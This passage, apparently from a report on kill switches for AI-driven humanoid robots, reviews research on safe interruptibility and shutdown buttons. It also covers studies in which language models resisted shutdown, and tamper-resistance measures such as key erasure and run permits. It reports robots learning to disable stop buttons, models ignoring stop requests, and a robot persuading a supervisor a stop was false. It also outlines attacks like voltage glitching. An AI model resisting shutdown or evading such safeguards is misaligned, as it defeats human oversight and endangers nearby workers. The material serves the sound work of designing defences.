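False trips weaken the argument further when a monitor rather than a human triggers the stop. In the earlier example without confirmation, only about one stop in 2,900 responded to a real breach, so a robot that knew this would treat a stop as very weak evidence that it was doing harm. Accepting the stop would still be right if a real breach were more than about 2,900 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. An injury may well be that much worse, but the robot would have to value injuries correctly to reach the same conclusion.

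### Learning that ignores interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns while it works. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, which earns it nothing. Carrying boxes then earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and neglects the more important job.

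The stops have changed this robot's behaviour even though it never touches a button. The change could look like an improvement. If the robot avoids people because its monitor stops it near them, it is doing roughly what its designers intended. But it could also drift towards badly lit aisles, where the monitor misses more breaches, which its designers did not intend.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. Whether this removes the bias depends on how the robot learns. Many learning programs keep an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target. Two well-known methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, use different targets:

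$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes.

Suppose that in the new situation walking on is worth 10 and standing still is worth 2, with $r$ at 0 and $\gamma$ at 0.9. The Q-learning target is 9 whether or not someone stops the robot. The Sarsa target is 9 if the robot walks on and 1.8 if someone stops it. If someone stops it half the time, the Sarsa target averages 5.4, and the robot learns to avoid that situation. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, which means that the robot eventually acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.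 Sarsa needs a small change to be safely interruptible: it must compute its target from the action the robot would have chosen without the stop.

The proof requires the robot to keep exploring, so at first it must sometimes ignore the stop signal, which would be unacceptable in a safety trigger. The share of signals it obeys rises only gradually towards 100%. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, with its constant set to 1, the robot obeys about 93% of signals after a million steps, or 28 hours at ten steps a second. A smaller constant would raise this figure, but never quite to 100%. A designer can make the robot obey every signal from the start, but then it is no longer guaranteed to learn its task properly.

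The result may also not cover every learning method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, are not safely interruptible, although a simple change sometimes fixes this. Engineers often use these methods to train walking robots.

Acting as if no stop will ever come is also a problem for a humanoid because it can stop safely only from some positions. It ought to plan for stops, for example by not leaning far over a conveyor when a person is approaching. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the related case of a robot that will be switched off every night at two o'clock. Such a robot should prepare by finishing or securing its work, and they suspect that this needs a completely different method.

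### Indifference to being stopped

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI indifferent to whether people destroy it, so that it would have no reason to seize the means of doing so. Soares and colleagues developed the idea for a shutdown button. They set five conditions:

1. The system shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent the press.
3. It has no reason to cause the press.
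4. Any new systems it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third conditions are hard to meet together. If the warehouse robot's expected reward is 100 points for an uninterrupted shift and 10 for shutting down properly, it gains 90 points by avoiding the button. If the designer raised the reward for shutting down to 150, the robot would gain by getting itself stopped, perhaps by misbehaving until someone pressed the button.

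Soares and colleagues therefore examine a compensation that always equals the difference:

$$f = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}]$$

where $U_N$ is the score for normal work, $U_S$ is the score for shutting down, and $E$ means the expected value. In the example $f$ is 90, so the robot expects 100 points either way. If a large order raises the value of its shift to 130, the compensation rises to 120 and the robot stays indifferent.

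The scheme fails the fourth condition because the compensation also covers damage to the stop itself. Suppose skipping a daily test of its stop function saves the robot work worth 1 point but makes any shutdown go so badly that it scores −1,000. The shift is then worth 101 points and the compensation rises to 1,101, so the robot expects 101 points whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore skips the test. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the saving and however bad the shutdown. Their own example is an AI that writes software for construction machinery and won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines obey a stop.

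The scheme can also break the third condition. Suppose the robot gets 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. If the robot arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, then every toss without a press is a head. Under the formula, this arrangement is worth 10, because when the button is pressed the robot gets the score it would expect without a press. A robot built this way might cause its own shutdown whenever a shift was going badly.

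Soares and colleagues stress that this is a simplified model for studying incentives, and that they don't expect to install it in a physical machine. It also requires a goal written as an explicit formula, which a language model doesn't have.

Later work claims to do better. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to change a system's goal that is said to meet every condition except the fourth, and adds an extension for that one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training an AI to prefer one course of events over another only when both last equally long, which would leave it no reason to prolong its own operation.

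In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that training an AI this way makes it less useful. In his example, an agent in a simple game can collect more coins by extending its run from two steps to five. An agent trained this way still chooses at random between the short and the long run, however many coins the long one offers. A warehouse robot with the same indifference might not recharge its battery.

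### A virtual world behind the button

Riedl and Harrison modify the stop button to keep the robot from learning that being stopped reduces its reward. When someone presses the button, people take over the robot's body by remote control, and the learning program receives signals from a simulation of the same workplace, where it continues its task and keeps earning reward.

One experiment used a simulated robot in a small grid. The robot earned 10 points for each step in a blue cell and lost 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated human walked around the grid and regularly pressed a button, after which the robot was moved away from the blue cell. Each setting had 10,000 training runs of 1,000 steps each.

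| Setting | Points in a run | Did the robot disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, with the virtual world | 9,967 | No |

The robot would lose reward while walking back to the blue cell in the real world, so Riedl and Harrison run two copies of the AI for a time. One copy, with its learning switched off, walks the real body back, while the other keeps learning in the simulation until the body is in place. Without this step, the robot scored 9,758 and left the button alone in the original layout. When the researchers moved the button and removed the penalty for being away from the blue cell, it disabled the button every time. With both copies running, it left the button alone in the new layout too.

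Riedl and Harrison's method has not been proved to work. A simulation can match a grid exactly, but a real warehouse is much harder to imitate. The simulation would have to begin in mid-step with the right load in the robot's hands, and include the worker whose approach caused the stop. Meanwhile, the fallback controller would need the real sensor readings to keep the robot upright. Riedl and Harrison also say they can promise nothing if the AI can inspect or change its own code. The switch between the real and simulated signals would therefore need the same protection as the trigger.

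A much easier remedy is to switch off learning before the robot enters the warehouse, which solves most of the trial-and-error problem. In the second row of the table, a robot that had finished learning before anyone interrupted it lost a good deal of reward but never disabled the button. Orseau and Armstrong likewise point out that stops cause no bias if they begin only after the robot has learned its task. Switching off learning does not help with a planner that can work out from its general knowledge what a stop would do to its task.

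### What current models do

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that a language model driving a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate, since 3 in 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Critics reply that such results may come from ambiguous instructions. A model told to finish a task, with no explanation of the shutdown, may treat the shutdown as an obstacle. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the instructions told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% in one and 2% in another, but only to 72% in the third. The third model's rate fell to 2% when the instructions put shutdown above everything else. According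 to Thorstad, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. In Palisade Research's simulated trials, however, explicit instructions reduced resistance but did not end it.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded programming work and gave seven current models a way to check whether each request came from the authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests in one set of programming tasks, 3.6% in another and 1.4% in recorded sessions with developers. The highest failure rate for a single model was 11.7%.

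The team also ran a smaller set of tests in which the models had no way to check whether the request was genuine. In the harder set of tasks, the worst model's failure rate rose to 47.5%, and that of Fable 5, one of the most compliant models, rose from 0.0% to 23.0%. So ambiguity explains much, but not all, of the failures. In the developer sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some of these were mistakes rather than resistance, because the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing. In others, the model prioritized the unfinished task.

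The figure for Fable 5 also shows why a designer shouldn't treat a model's cooperation as a safety function. The model's rate was near zero, but it jumped to nearly one in four after a change in how the request arrived. The single hardware channel described earlier would fail on 0.44% of demands, which is worse than a rate near zero, but that figure comes from faults that occur at a roughly constant rate.

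A more obedient model can also be easier to stop with a false request. When Biyani and colleagues planted false stop requests in files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeys genuine requests, stopped for 26 of 32. Qwen 3.8 27B, which complied least in the harder tasks, stopped for none. A trigger outside the AI avoids this trade-off because the AI doesn't have to judge who sent the signal.

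### From resistance to catastrophe

Some researchers see resistance to shutdown as a step towards existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent. Thorstad accepts that some systems resist in some situations but doubts that this supports the conclusion about catastrophe. The experiments involved no serious harm, and a model that keeps working on mathematics problems after a vague warning might behave differently if told it was about to cause a disaster.

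He also questions the argument from goals. Staying switched on may help an AI with one goal, such as moving boxes, but it may have others, such as respecting what people want, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them. He thinks an urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, so it should change what the AI expects to happen if it carries on. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him.

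This last argument relies on much the same conditions as the off-switch game. The AI must care about the harm and regard the person asking it to stop as well informed. Thorstad is right that nobody has shown these conditions would fail in a catastrophe, but nobody has shown they would hold either. The dispute matters less for a humanoid in a warehouse, because a 129 kg robot that ignored one stop in a hundred would endanger the people around it even if no AI ever threatened humanity.

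### What a designer can rely on

Training can reduce an AI's motive to resist being stopped. The designer of the warehouse robot can switch off learning during work and score the robot so that an interrupted shift doesn't count against it. If engineers later retrain the AI on records from the warehouse, they have to correct for the stops in those records. Orseau and Armstrong warn that simply deleting the interrupted runs is likely to introduce another bias. The AI's instructions should state that a stop takes priority over any task and explain how to comply. Engineers can't derive a failure rate from these measures to add to those of the sensors and switches, so the calculation for the trigger should assume that the AI gives no help.

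Making the stop system independent of the AI removes some of the AI's means of resisting, but the AI still controls the robot's body and may be able to talk. Soares and colleagues include persuading people among the ways a capable system could avoid being stopped. A robot could tell the supervisor that the last stop was a false alarm, and in a warehouse where nearly all stops are false alarms, the supervisor would probably believe it. The supervisor should therefore use the monitor's own record, not the robot's account, to decide whether to restart the robot.

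## Detecting and answering tampering

A supervisor who no longer trusts the monitor may do more than restart the robot. Anyone with a screwdriver, a laptop and an undisturbed hour can change the speed limit or replace the safety processor. A trigger therefore needs a way to detect interference and a planned response, and the right choice of both depends on who is interfering.

### Who tampers, and why

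Workers mostly want fewer interruptions, which they might get by putting the robot into a service mode that ignores people.

Owners can get more output by raising a robot's speed limit. Suppose the robot takes 60 seconds per box and spends 30 of them walking. Raising the limit from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second cuts the walking to 20 seconds, so the robot moves 20% more boxes. But if it still slows by 1 metre per second every second, it now takes 1.5 seconds to stop. The robot and a person walking towards each other could cover about 4.1 metres before the robot stopped, but the monitor would still trigger the stop when they were 3 metres apart, about a metre too late. The owner benefits from the extra output every day and may never notice the shortfall.

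Thieves want a working robot, or at least parts they can sell. Other attackers may want to make the robot attack someone, or copy the secret keys that let a computer pass for the real monitor. A worker who tampers with the robot has a few minutes and needs it to keep running afterwards, whereas a thief can take it home and work on it for weeks.

### What German inspectors found

The best evidence about workers comes from German metalworking companies. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) reports a study for HVBG, then the umbrella organisation of the industrial accident insurers. The study collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% from inspectors and safety professionals and the rest from other company staff on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that people had bypassed almost 37% of the protective devices on machines. *Bypassing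 and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% bypassed permanently and 23% temporarily. The companies' own safety professionals gave a lower total of just under a third. All these figures are informed opinion, because nobody counted the devices.

Respondents most often named saving time as a reason. Saving time, pressure to perform and higher production together made up 43% of the answers.

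The same project examined 202 actual bypasses, which took about 12 minutes each on average. Roughly three quarters needed no special tool or key. Most of the machines were fairly new. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to do it, and in 10 the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a code or a key. When people bypassed a safeguard for one kind of task, they left it bypassed during normal automatic running 69% of the time.

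Some operators had little choice, because about 30% to 40% of the machines on which people had bypassed a safeguard for automatic running or setup offered no safe way to do the job. Operators also rated the danger lower than inspectors did, at an average of 2.53 compared with 4.23 on a scale from 1 to 6. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to experience, because people who work for years on a bypassed machine without an accident come to regard it as harmless.

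Inspectors recorded only the bypasses they could see or that staff showed them, so the study probably missed many software changes. This matters for humanoids because the easiest way to bypass their safeguards is likely to be changing a setting.

A later survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, drew 839 responses between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and permanently on 10%. The lower figure doesn't show an improvement on the earlier survey's 37%, because the later survey counted machines instead of devices, covered many more industries, and found some of its respondents through trade fairs and social media. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the earlier sample, the figure was 39.6% of machines. Most respondents (57.3%) believed that bypassing had declined over ten years, but the two surveys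 can't confirm this.

In both surveys, clearing faults and setting up were among the main occasions for defeating safeguards. In the later one, 63.3% of respondents named clearing faults as a task for which people most often defeat safeguards, 52.1% named setting up and 51.1% named repair. Half said a superior had known of a case in their company. In companies whose managers tolerated bypassing, safeguards were defeated on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and the accident rate was about twice as high. Tolerance may not be the whole cause, because a company with awkward machines could have both more bypassing and more forgiving managers. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to bypassed safeguards, but DGUV's published results do not include this figure.

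In the survey, 14.9% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat protective devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as interlocked doors. According to DGUV, people find protective devices like light barriers less of a hindrance. This is mildly encouraging for humanoids, which rely mostly on sensors, but a humanoid would lose this advantage if its monitor tripped for no reason several times a shift.

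### Removing the reason to bypass

ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on machine guards, treats bypassing as something designers should expect. The final draft of its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), defines defeat as any reasonably foreseeable action, by hand or with readily available objects, that makes an interlock ineffective. Its examples of such objects include coins, adhesive tape, wire and spare keys.

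Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* describes the steps in the previous edition of the standard. Designers first install the interlock properly, then ask whether anyone would still have a reason to defeat it. If so, they try to remove the reason, for example by adding a special mode for finding faults or changing tools. They add obstacles only if a reason remains. Although Fortress sells interlocks, it argues that making them harder to defeat just moves the problem elsewhere, which fits the German findings.

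ISO 14119 covers guards, and a walking robot has no door to interlock, but a designer can ask the same question of every occasion on which the robot's trigger gets in someone's way:

| Occasion | Reason to bypass the trigger | Change that removes the reason |
|---|---|---|
| A picker shares an aisle with the robot | It stops every time they pass | Slower movement near people, so that a shorter distance is enough |
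| A box jams in the robot's hands | The robot won't move with a person beside it | A mode that moves one arm slowly while the person holds an enabling device |
| A technician tests a new knee | The monitor ends every test | A frame that holds the robot up, with limits made for testing |
| Orders pile up before a holiday | A faster robot moves more boxes | Delivery targets that assume the permitted speed |

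The last measures are obstacles to tampering. In *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119*, Görnemann (2016) lists mounting a switch out of reach, hiding it, fixing it so that nobody can detach it, and testing it regularly. He also describes a rule for magnetic door locks, which a strong person can pull open without breaking them. After someone forces such a lock, the machine must stay off for about as long as a repair would take. A built-in delay of 10 minutes satisfies the rule and is long enough that forcing the door to save a minute isn't worthwhile.

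A humanoid could have a similar delay after someone cancels a protective stop without clearing its cause. The delay must not apply after false trips, or the monitor's errors would hold up staff and give them a new reason to bypass it.

KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) covers detecting tampering as well as preventing and obstructing it, using controllers that check whether their readings make sense. For example, if the warehouse robot walks five metres and its laser scanner measures the same distances throughout, something is probably covering the scanner. This check needs no extra hardware and would catch a common kind of bypass that a sealed box cannot prevent.

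### Seals, sensors and signed software

Better working modes do not deter thieves. Engineers use three kinds of protection against thieves and other attackers. Tamper-evident parts show afterwards that someone interfered, tamper-resistant parts make interference hard, and tamper-responsive parts act automatically when they detect it.

A numbered seal across the cover of the safety processor is the cheapest tamper-evident measure, but it works only if someone regularly checks the number against a list. Petrie and Aarne (2025) say in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they think it would be hard to do this unnoticed to a large share of the machines in a data centre. That difficulty doesn't protect a single robot, because a thief who wants only one robot doesn't have to tamper with many machines.

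A tamper-responsive enclosure has a thin conductor running back and forth through every wall, and a small circuit keeps measuring the conductor's resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge). A drill that cuts the conductor, or a probe that touches it, changes the reading. A light sensor in the dark interior detects an opened lid. Temperature sensors detect attempts to freeze a memory chip, which an attacker may do before cutting its power because memory chips can hold their contents for longer when cold.

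*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a newer method that sends radio waves through the enclosure and measures how they reflect. A breach would probably change the reflections. According to Petrie and Aarne, researchers have so far tested the prototype's detection only with metal probes. In a robot, the method would suit a rigid box better than the whole torso, where moving cables would constantly change the reflections.

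Signed start-up software protects against someone who replaces a program without opening the robot. The manufacturer signs the approved software with a secret key. When the robot starts, a small unchangeable program in the chip checks the signature with the matching public key and stops the start-up if the signature is wrong. The chip also stores the lowest version number it will accept, so that an attacker cannot install an old signed version with a known flaw.

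The usual physical attack on the signature check is a voltage glitch. The attacker installs altered software and then disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment of the check, so that the chip wrongly accepts the signature. Sensors can detect the disturbance, and the chip can repeat the check several times and compare the results. But a valid signature proves only who approved the software. It does not cover settings such as the speed limit unless the manufacturer signs those too.

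If a sensor detects an intrusion, the usual response is to erase the secret keys. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so a circuit can wipe it almost instantly, and without it the robot can no longer prove its identity or unlock its drives. *Physical Security* (2024), a guide from the chip maker AMD, describes functions that monitor a chip for tampering and erase a key in battery-powered memory. AMD leaves the coatings and enclosures to the company that builds the device, in this case the robot maker.

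Another approach computes the key at each start instead of storing it. The circuit measures tiny irregularities in the enclosure, such as variations in the electrical properties of its mesh, and derives the key from them. Drilling through the wall changes the irregularities and so destroys the key. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. It needs no battery, but computing the key may take seconds, so Petrie and Aarne suggest pairing it with sensors that react within milliseconds.

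### What each FIPS 140-3 level resists

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the devices that store and use secret keys. Its four levels help show how much protection a measure provides. The middle column below is based on AMD and a summary by the testing company atsec (2019), and the last column applies each level to the box that holds the warehouse robot's keys.

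| Level | Physical protection | Attacker it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None who can open the cover |
| 2 | Opaque cover that shows signs of tampering | An employee who fears discovery |
| 3 | Strong enclosure; erases keys when someone opens a cover or door; withstands abnormal voltage and temperature, or has passed tests for them | A thief with ordinary tools |
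| 4 | Detects intrusion anywhere in the enclosure; active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, and against deliberately caused faults | A skilled attacker who drills through a wall or uses voltage glitches |

The standard requires individually numbered seals only at level 3 and above, as atsec (2024) notes. At level 2, an employee could therefore replace a broken seal with an identical new one.

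Level 3 seems a sensible minimum for a robot left in an unguarded warehouse overnight. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of only four devices rated Level 4, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of these, although someone had broken an older IBM device.

NIST, the US standards institute, calls the levels "qualitative". They give no hourly rate of successful attacks, so an engineer can't add them to the dangerous failure rates of the sensors and switches. They also apply only to the module that holds the keys, so someone could still tape over the cameras of a robot with a level 4 module.

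### Safe now, unusable later

A trigger that detects tampering has to make the robot safe at once and keep anyone from using it later. These two responses can conflict. The enclosure has to erase its keys within milliseconds, before an attacker can read them, but if the joint drives needed those keys to accept each command, erasing them would make the robot fall mid-step.

Using the secret key only at start-up avoids the conflict. When someone switches the robot on, each drive sends the key module a random number and accepts commands only if the module returns the right answer, which it computes with the secret key. The drive then stays unlocked until the next time safe torque off removes its force. An intrusion in mid-step would lead to this sequence:

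1. A sensor detects the intrusion, and the tamper circuit erases the secret keys within a few milliseconds.
2. The same circuit signals the safety processor, which puts the fallback controller in charge.
3. The robot comes to a standstill and sits down, using the drives it unlocked at start-up.
4. Safe torque off removes the force from the joints, and the drives lock.
5. At the next start, the module can't answer the drives, so the robot stays down until the manufacturer has inspected it and installed new keys.

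The hardwired timer that backs up the ordinary stop should also limit the third step to a few seconds. Otherwise, an attacker who blocked the signal to the safety processor could keep an unlocked robot running indefinitely. If the robot did not sit down in time, it would fall, as it would after any other failed stop.

Most people will open a robot while it is off or sitting, when the circuit can erase the keys without having to stop any movement.

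### Run permits

Key erasure depends on a sensor detecting the intrusion, but a thief can carry a robot away without opening it. A run permit, which is a signed authorisation that expires, covers this case because the robot will not start or keep running without it.

Suppose the warehouse robot needs a 10-minute permit and asks for a new one every 2 minutes. Its key module sends the operator's server a signed request with a fresh random number. The server checks that nobody has reported the robot stolen, then signs a permit that contains the same number. Because the number is new each time, a thief can't replay an old permit. The module measures the 10 minutes with its own timer, so a thief can't extend a permit by changing the clock on the robot's main computer.

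A permit that arrives at 12:00 is valid until 12:10, so the robot can miss the renewals at 12:02, 12:04, 12:06 and 12:08 without stopping, as long as the one at 12:10 arrives in time. If each renewal independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that five in a row fail is 1 in 10 billion. A fleet of 100 robots running continuously would then lose a permit this way about once in 380 years.

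Real network failures are rarely independent. If the server is down for 15 minutes, every robot in the fleet stops, all of them between 8 and 10 minutes after the failure begins. A longer permit helps with this, but it also gives a thief more time:

| Permit length | Renewal interval | Missed renewals it survives | Outage it always survives | Longest run after revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12 seconds | 4 | 48 seconds | 1 minute |
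| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 4 | 8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 | 23 hours | 24 hours |

If the operator revokes the 10-minute permit just after a renewal, the robot can keep running for the full 10 minutes and walk 600 metres. It still has 8 minutes if the operator revokes the permit just before a renewal is due. Either delay is short enough to make a stolen robot worthless to a thief, but a blow from its arm takes less than a second, so the monitor has to prevent the blow. Shortening the permit to a fraction of a second would make it similar to the Siemens radio link, which stops the robot after 192 milliseconds without a signal, but the robot would then stop at every brief loss of signal.

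A robot can shut down gradually as its permit runs out. With 2 minutes left, it can put down its box and walk to a place where it blocks nobody. When the permit expires, it sits and its drives lock.

Petrie and Aarne describe a similar scheme for AI chips, whose built-in software would need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Renewal could depend on evidence that the owner had kept to the rules. They also suggest that each chip could regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that someone investigates any chip that stops sending it. A robot's permit requests can serve the same purpose, since a robot with erased keys can't sign them. But whoever controls the permit server can stop the whole fleet, which makes the server a target for attackers.

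### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are the best-known locks that keep a stolen machine from working. They prevent anyone from arming an American nuclear weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them in 1962 for US weapons in Europe, many of which were stationed with allied forces. Much about them is secret, but designers built the later versions deep into the weapon, so bypassing the lock requires taking the weapon apart. Entering the wrong code repeatedly locks the weapon completely.

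Weapon locks limit the number of attempts and sit where a thief can't simply remove them, and both features carry over easily to a humanoid. Much of the rest of their design depends on conditions that a warehouse doesn't have. A locked weapon lies still and endangers nobody, so its lock never has to wait for a controlled stop. Soldiers guard the weapon and would search for it if it were stolen, so the lock may only have to hold until they find it. The weapon's owner also wants the lock to work, whereas the owner of a warehouse robot may be the person trying to get around it.

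A nuclear weapon is also much harder to rebuild than a robot. It detonates as designed only if its parts work together with extreme precision, so a thief who cuts out the lock may be left with something that doesn't work. A robot's motors will run on any controller that can drive them, so a thief who replaces the key module, the main computer and the electronics in every drive has a working robot without the trigger. A lock in each drive doesn't make theft impossible, but it is worth having because the thief must replace the electronics in every joint instead of one box.

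### Enclosures around AI chips

Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, use technology closer to a robot's. They would let AI developers prove how they use their chips without revealing trade secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which can check the chip's work against a set of rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a circuit wipes the secret keys. The circuit can also be set to destroy the chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

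Petrie and Aarne also consider destroying the chip with large capacitors, which could send a damaging voltage through it, or with a reactive powder ignited on its surface, which is more experimental. They argue that an enclosure that only shows tampering is enough to check how someone has used a chip in the past. To enforce promises about future use, they say, tampering must destroy the chip, because otherwise the owner could break open the enclosure later and keep using the chip.

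Blowing fuses can disable an AI chip in a rack within a millisecond without hurting anyone. A humanoid could fall if its chip were disabled while it was standing, so the fuses would have to be blown after it sat down. By then, erasing the keys would usually be enough.

The design also keeps its tamper circuit completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, and this part transfers better to robots. A robot's tamper circuit needs a line out to the safety processor, but no message from the network should be able to erase the keys. An operator who wants to disable a robot from a distance can instead refuse its next permit, which is easy to reverse.

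FlexHEGs remain proposals, and their hardest engineering problems differ from a robot's. A modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without giving an attacker a way in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and the fast connections between chips as unsolved problems. A small key module in a robot produces little heat and needs only a few slow connections, but unlike a chip in a server rack, it has to survive vibration, dust and falls.

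### What the protection costs

Falls are also likely to cause false tamper alarms, since a hard knock may crack the mesh. An hour in a cold store may cause one too, by taking a temperature sensor out of its range. If each robot had one false alarm in ten years, and the manufacturer needed three days to inspect it and install new keys, a fleet of 100 would have ten false alarms and lose 30 working days a year. A designer can reduce the loss by grading the response, so that an odd temperature leads to a stop and an inspection, and only a broken mesh erases the keys. But an attacker who knows the grading will look for a method that sets off only the milder response.

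Sealed parts are hard to repair. If a designer sealed the whole body and 30 parts inside it each needed attention once in ten years, someone would have to open the robot three times a year, and every opening would erase the keys. Sealing only a small module with two such parts would reduce this to once in five years. Technicians could then replace a knee or a camera without erasing the keys, which would also remove a reason to bypass the protection. In the later of the two German surveys, repair was among the most common occasions for bypassing protection.

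The sensors in the enclosure have to work while the robot is switched off, so they need their own battery. A 1,000 milliampere-hour cell supplying 10 microamperes lasts about 11 years in theory. At 100 microamperes it lasts 14 months, and a robot could spend that long in storage. If the same battery powers the memory that holds the keys, the keys are lost when it runs down and the robot needs a visit from the manufacturer, which is inconvenient but safe. If the keys outlast the battery, a thief could wait for the sensors to lose power and then open the enclosure undetected.

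An attacker with enough time and money can also practise. If each attempt on an enclosure has a 10% chance of success, someone with ten robots has a 65% chance of breaking into at least one, even without learning from the failures. Humanoids are sold openly, so buying robots to practise on may be legal. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, although nobody can say how much it would cost them to compromise each additional device.

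Every robot should have its own keys, so that compromising one robot doesn't unlock the others. If a thief copies a key from one robot into another, the permit server may receive two sets of requests under the same identity and can refuse both. This doesn't stop a thief who has replaced the electronics in every joint, because the robot then no longer needs permits.

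## Showing operators that the trigger cannot be disabled

No supplier can truthfully promise that nobody will ever disable a trigger. Anyone who can afford ten robots to practise on, or new electronics for every joint, will probably get past both key erasure and run permits. The promise is also untestable, because a thousand failed attempts wouldn't rule out a success by someone with better tools. A testable claim is that a specified party, with specified means and access, cannot disable the trigger without someone noticing within a specified time.

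For the warehouse robot, the four sources of defeat lead to four such claims:

| What might disable the trigger | Means and access | Who or what notices, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| A fault | Any single failure in the sensors, monitor or wiring | The watchdog, within 12 milliseconds, if the monitor freezes; otherwise the supervisor, at the next morning's stop test |
| An outside attacker | One person alone with the robot overnight, with hand tools and a laptop but no secret keys | The supervisor, next morning, because the robot won't start |
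| The robot's AI | Full control of the main computer, the joints and the loudspeaker | The safety processor, within a minute, at the next fingerprint check |
| The people who run the robot | A technician with a service password, adhesive tape and half an hour | Someone outside the warehouse, within a week, from the robot's records or an unannounced test |

A tester can check the second claim by spending a night with the robot and the tools, trying to disable the trigger without anyone noticing the next morning. The claim is false if the tester succeeds even once, and a failed attempt supports it only for attackers about as skilled as the tester.

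The last row needs someone outside the warehouse, because a supervisor who has bypassed the trigger is unlikely to report it. A week is a long time for a robot to work without a working trigger. At the earlier rate of one real breach in 10,000 shifts, a robot that works three shifts a day has about a 0.2% chance of a breach in that week, and a higher chance if someone disabled the trigger to make the robot faster.

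The table also leaves out some attackers, such as a government laboratory or a thief who rebuilds the robot. The supplier should tell the operator about these omissions so that the operator can take precautions, such as locking the building at night.

### Safety cases and certificates

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into smaller ones, and evidence for each of those. For the claim that the robot's AI cannot disable the trigger, the argument might be that the AI could do so only through the monitor, the sensors, the stop signal, the power path or the reset, and that each of these routes is closed. The evidence could include wiring diagrams and a test in which engineers ran a hostile program on the main computer, with no limits on what it could send to the safety processor.

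A written argument lets outsiders check for missing steps. A careful reader might object that this one omits persuasion as a way to disable the trigger. The supplier would then have to add persuasion as a sixth route and provide evidence that supervisors check the monitor's own record before a restart.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) sets out a similar sequence for assessing AI applications. The assessor analyses the risks, sets objectives with criteria for meeting them, and then examines the measures taken in the data, the AI component, the surrounding system and the application's operation. The measures in the surrounding system matter most for a kill switch.

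A safety case can look complete and still be wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who compiled its safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for decades. One defence is to hire a second team to write the opposing case, that the trigger can fail unnoticed, and to give the operator both documents.

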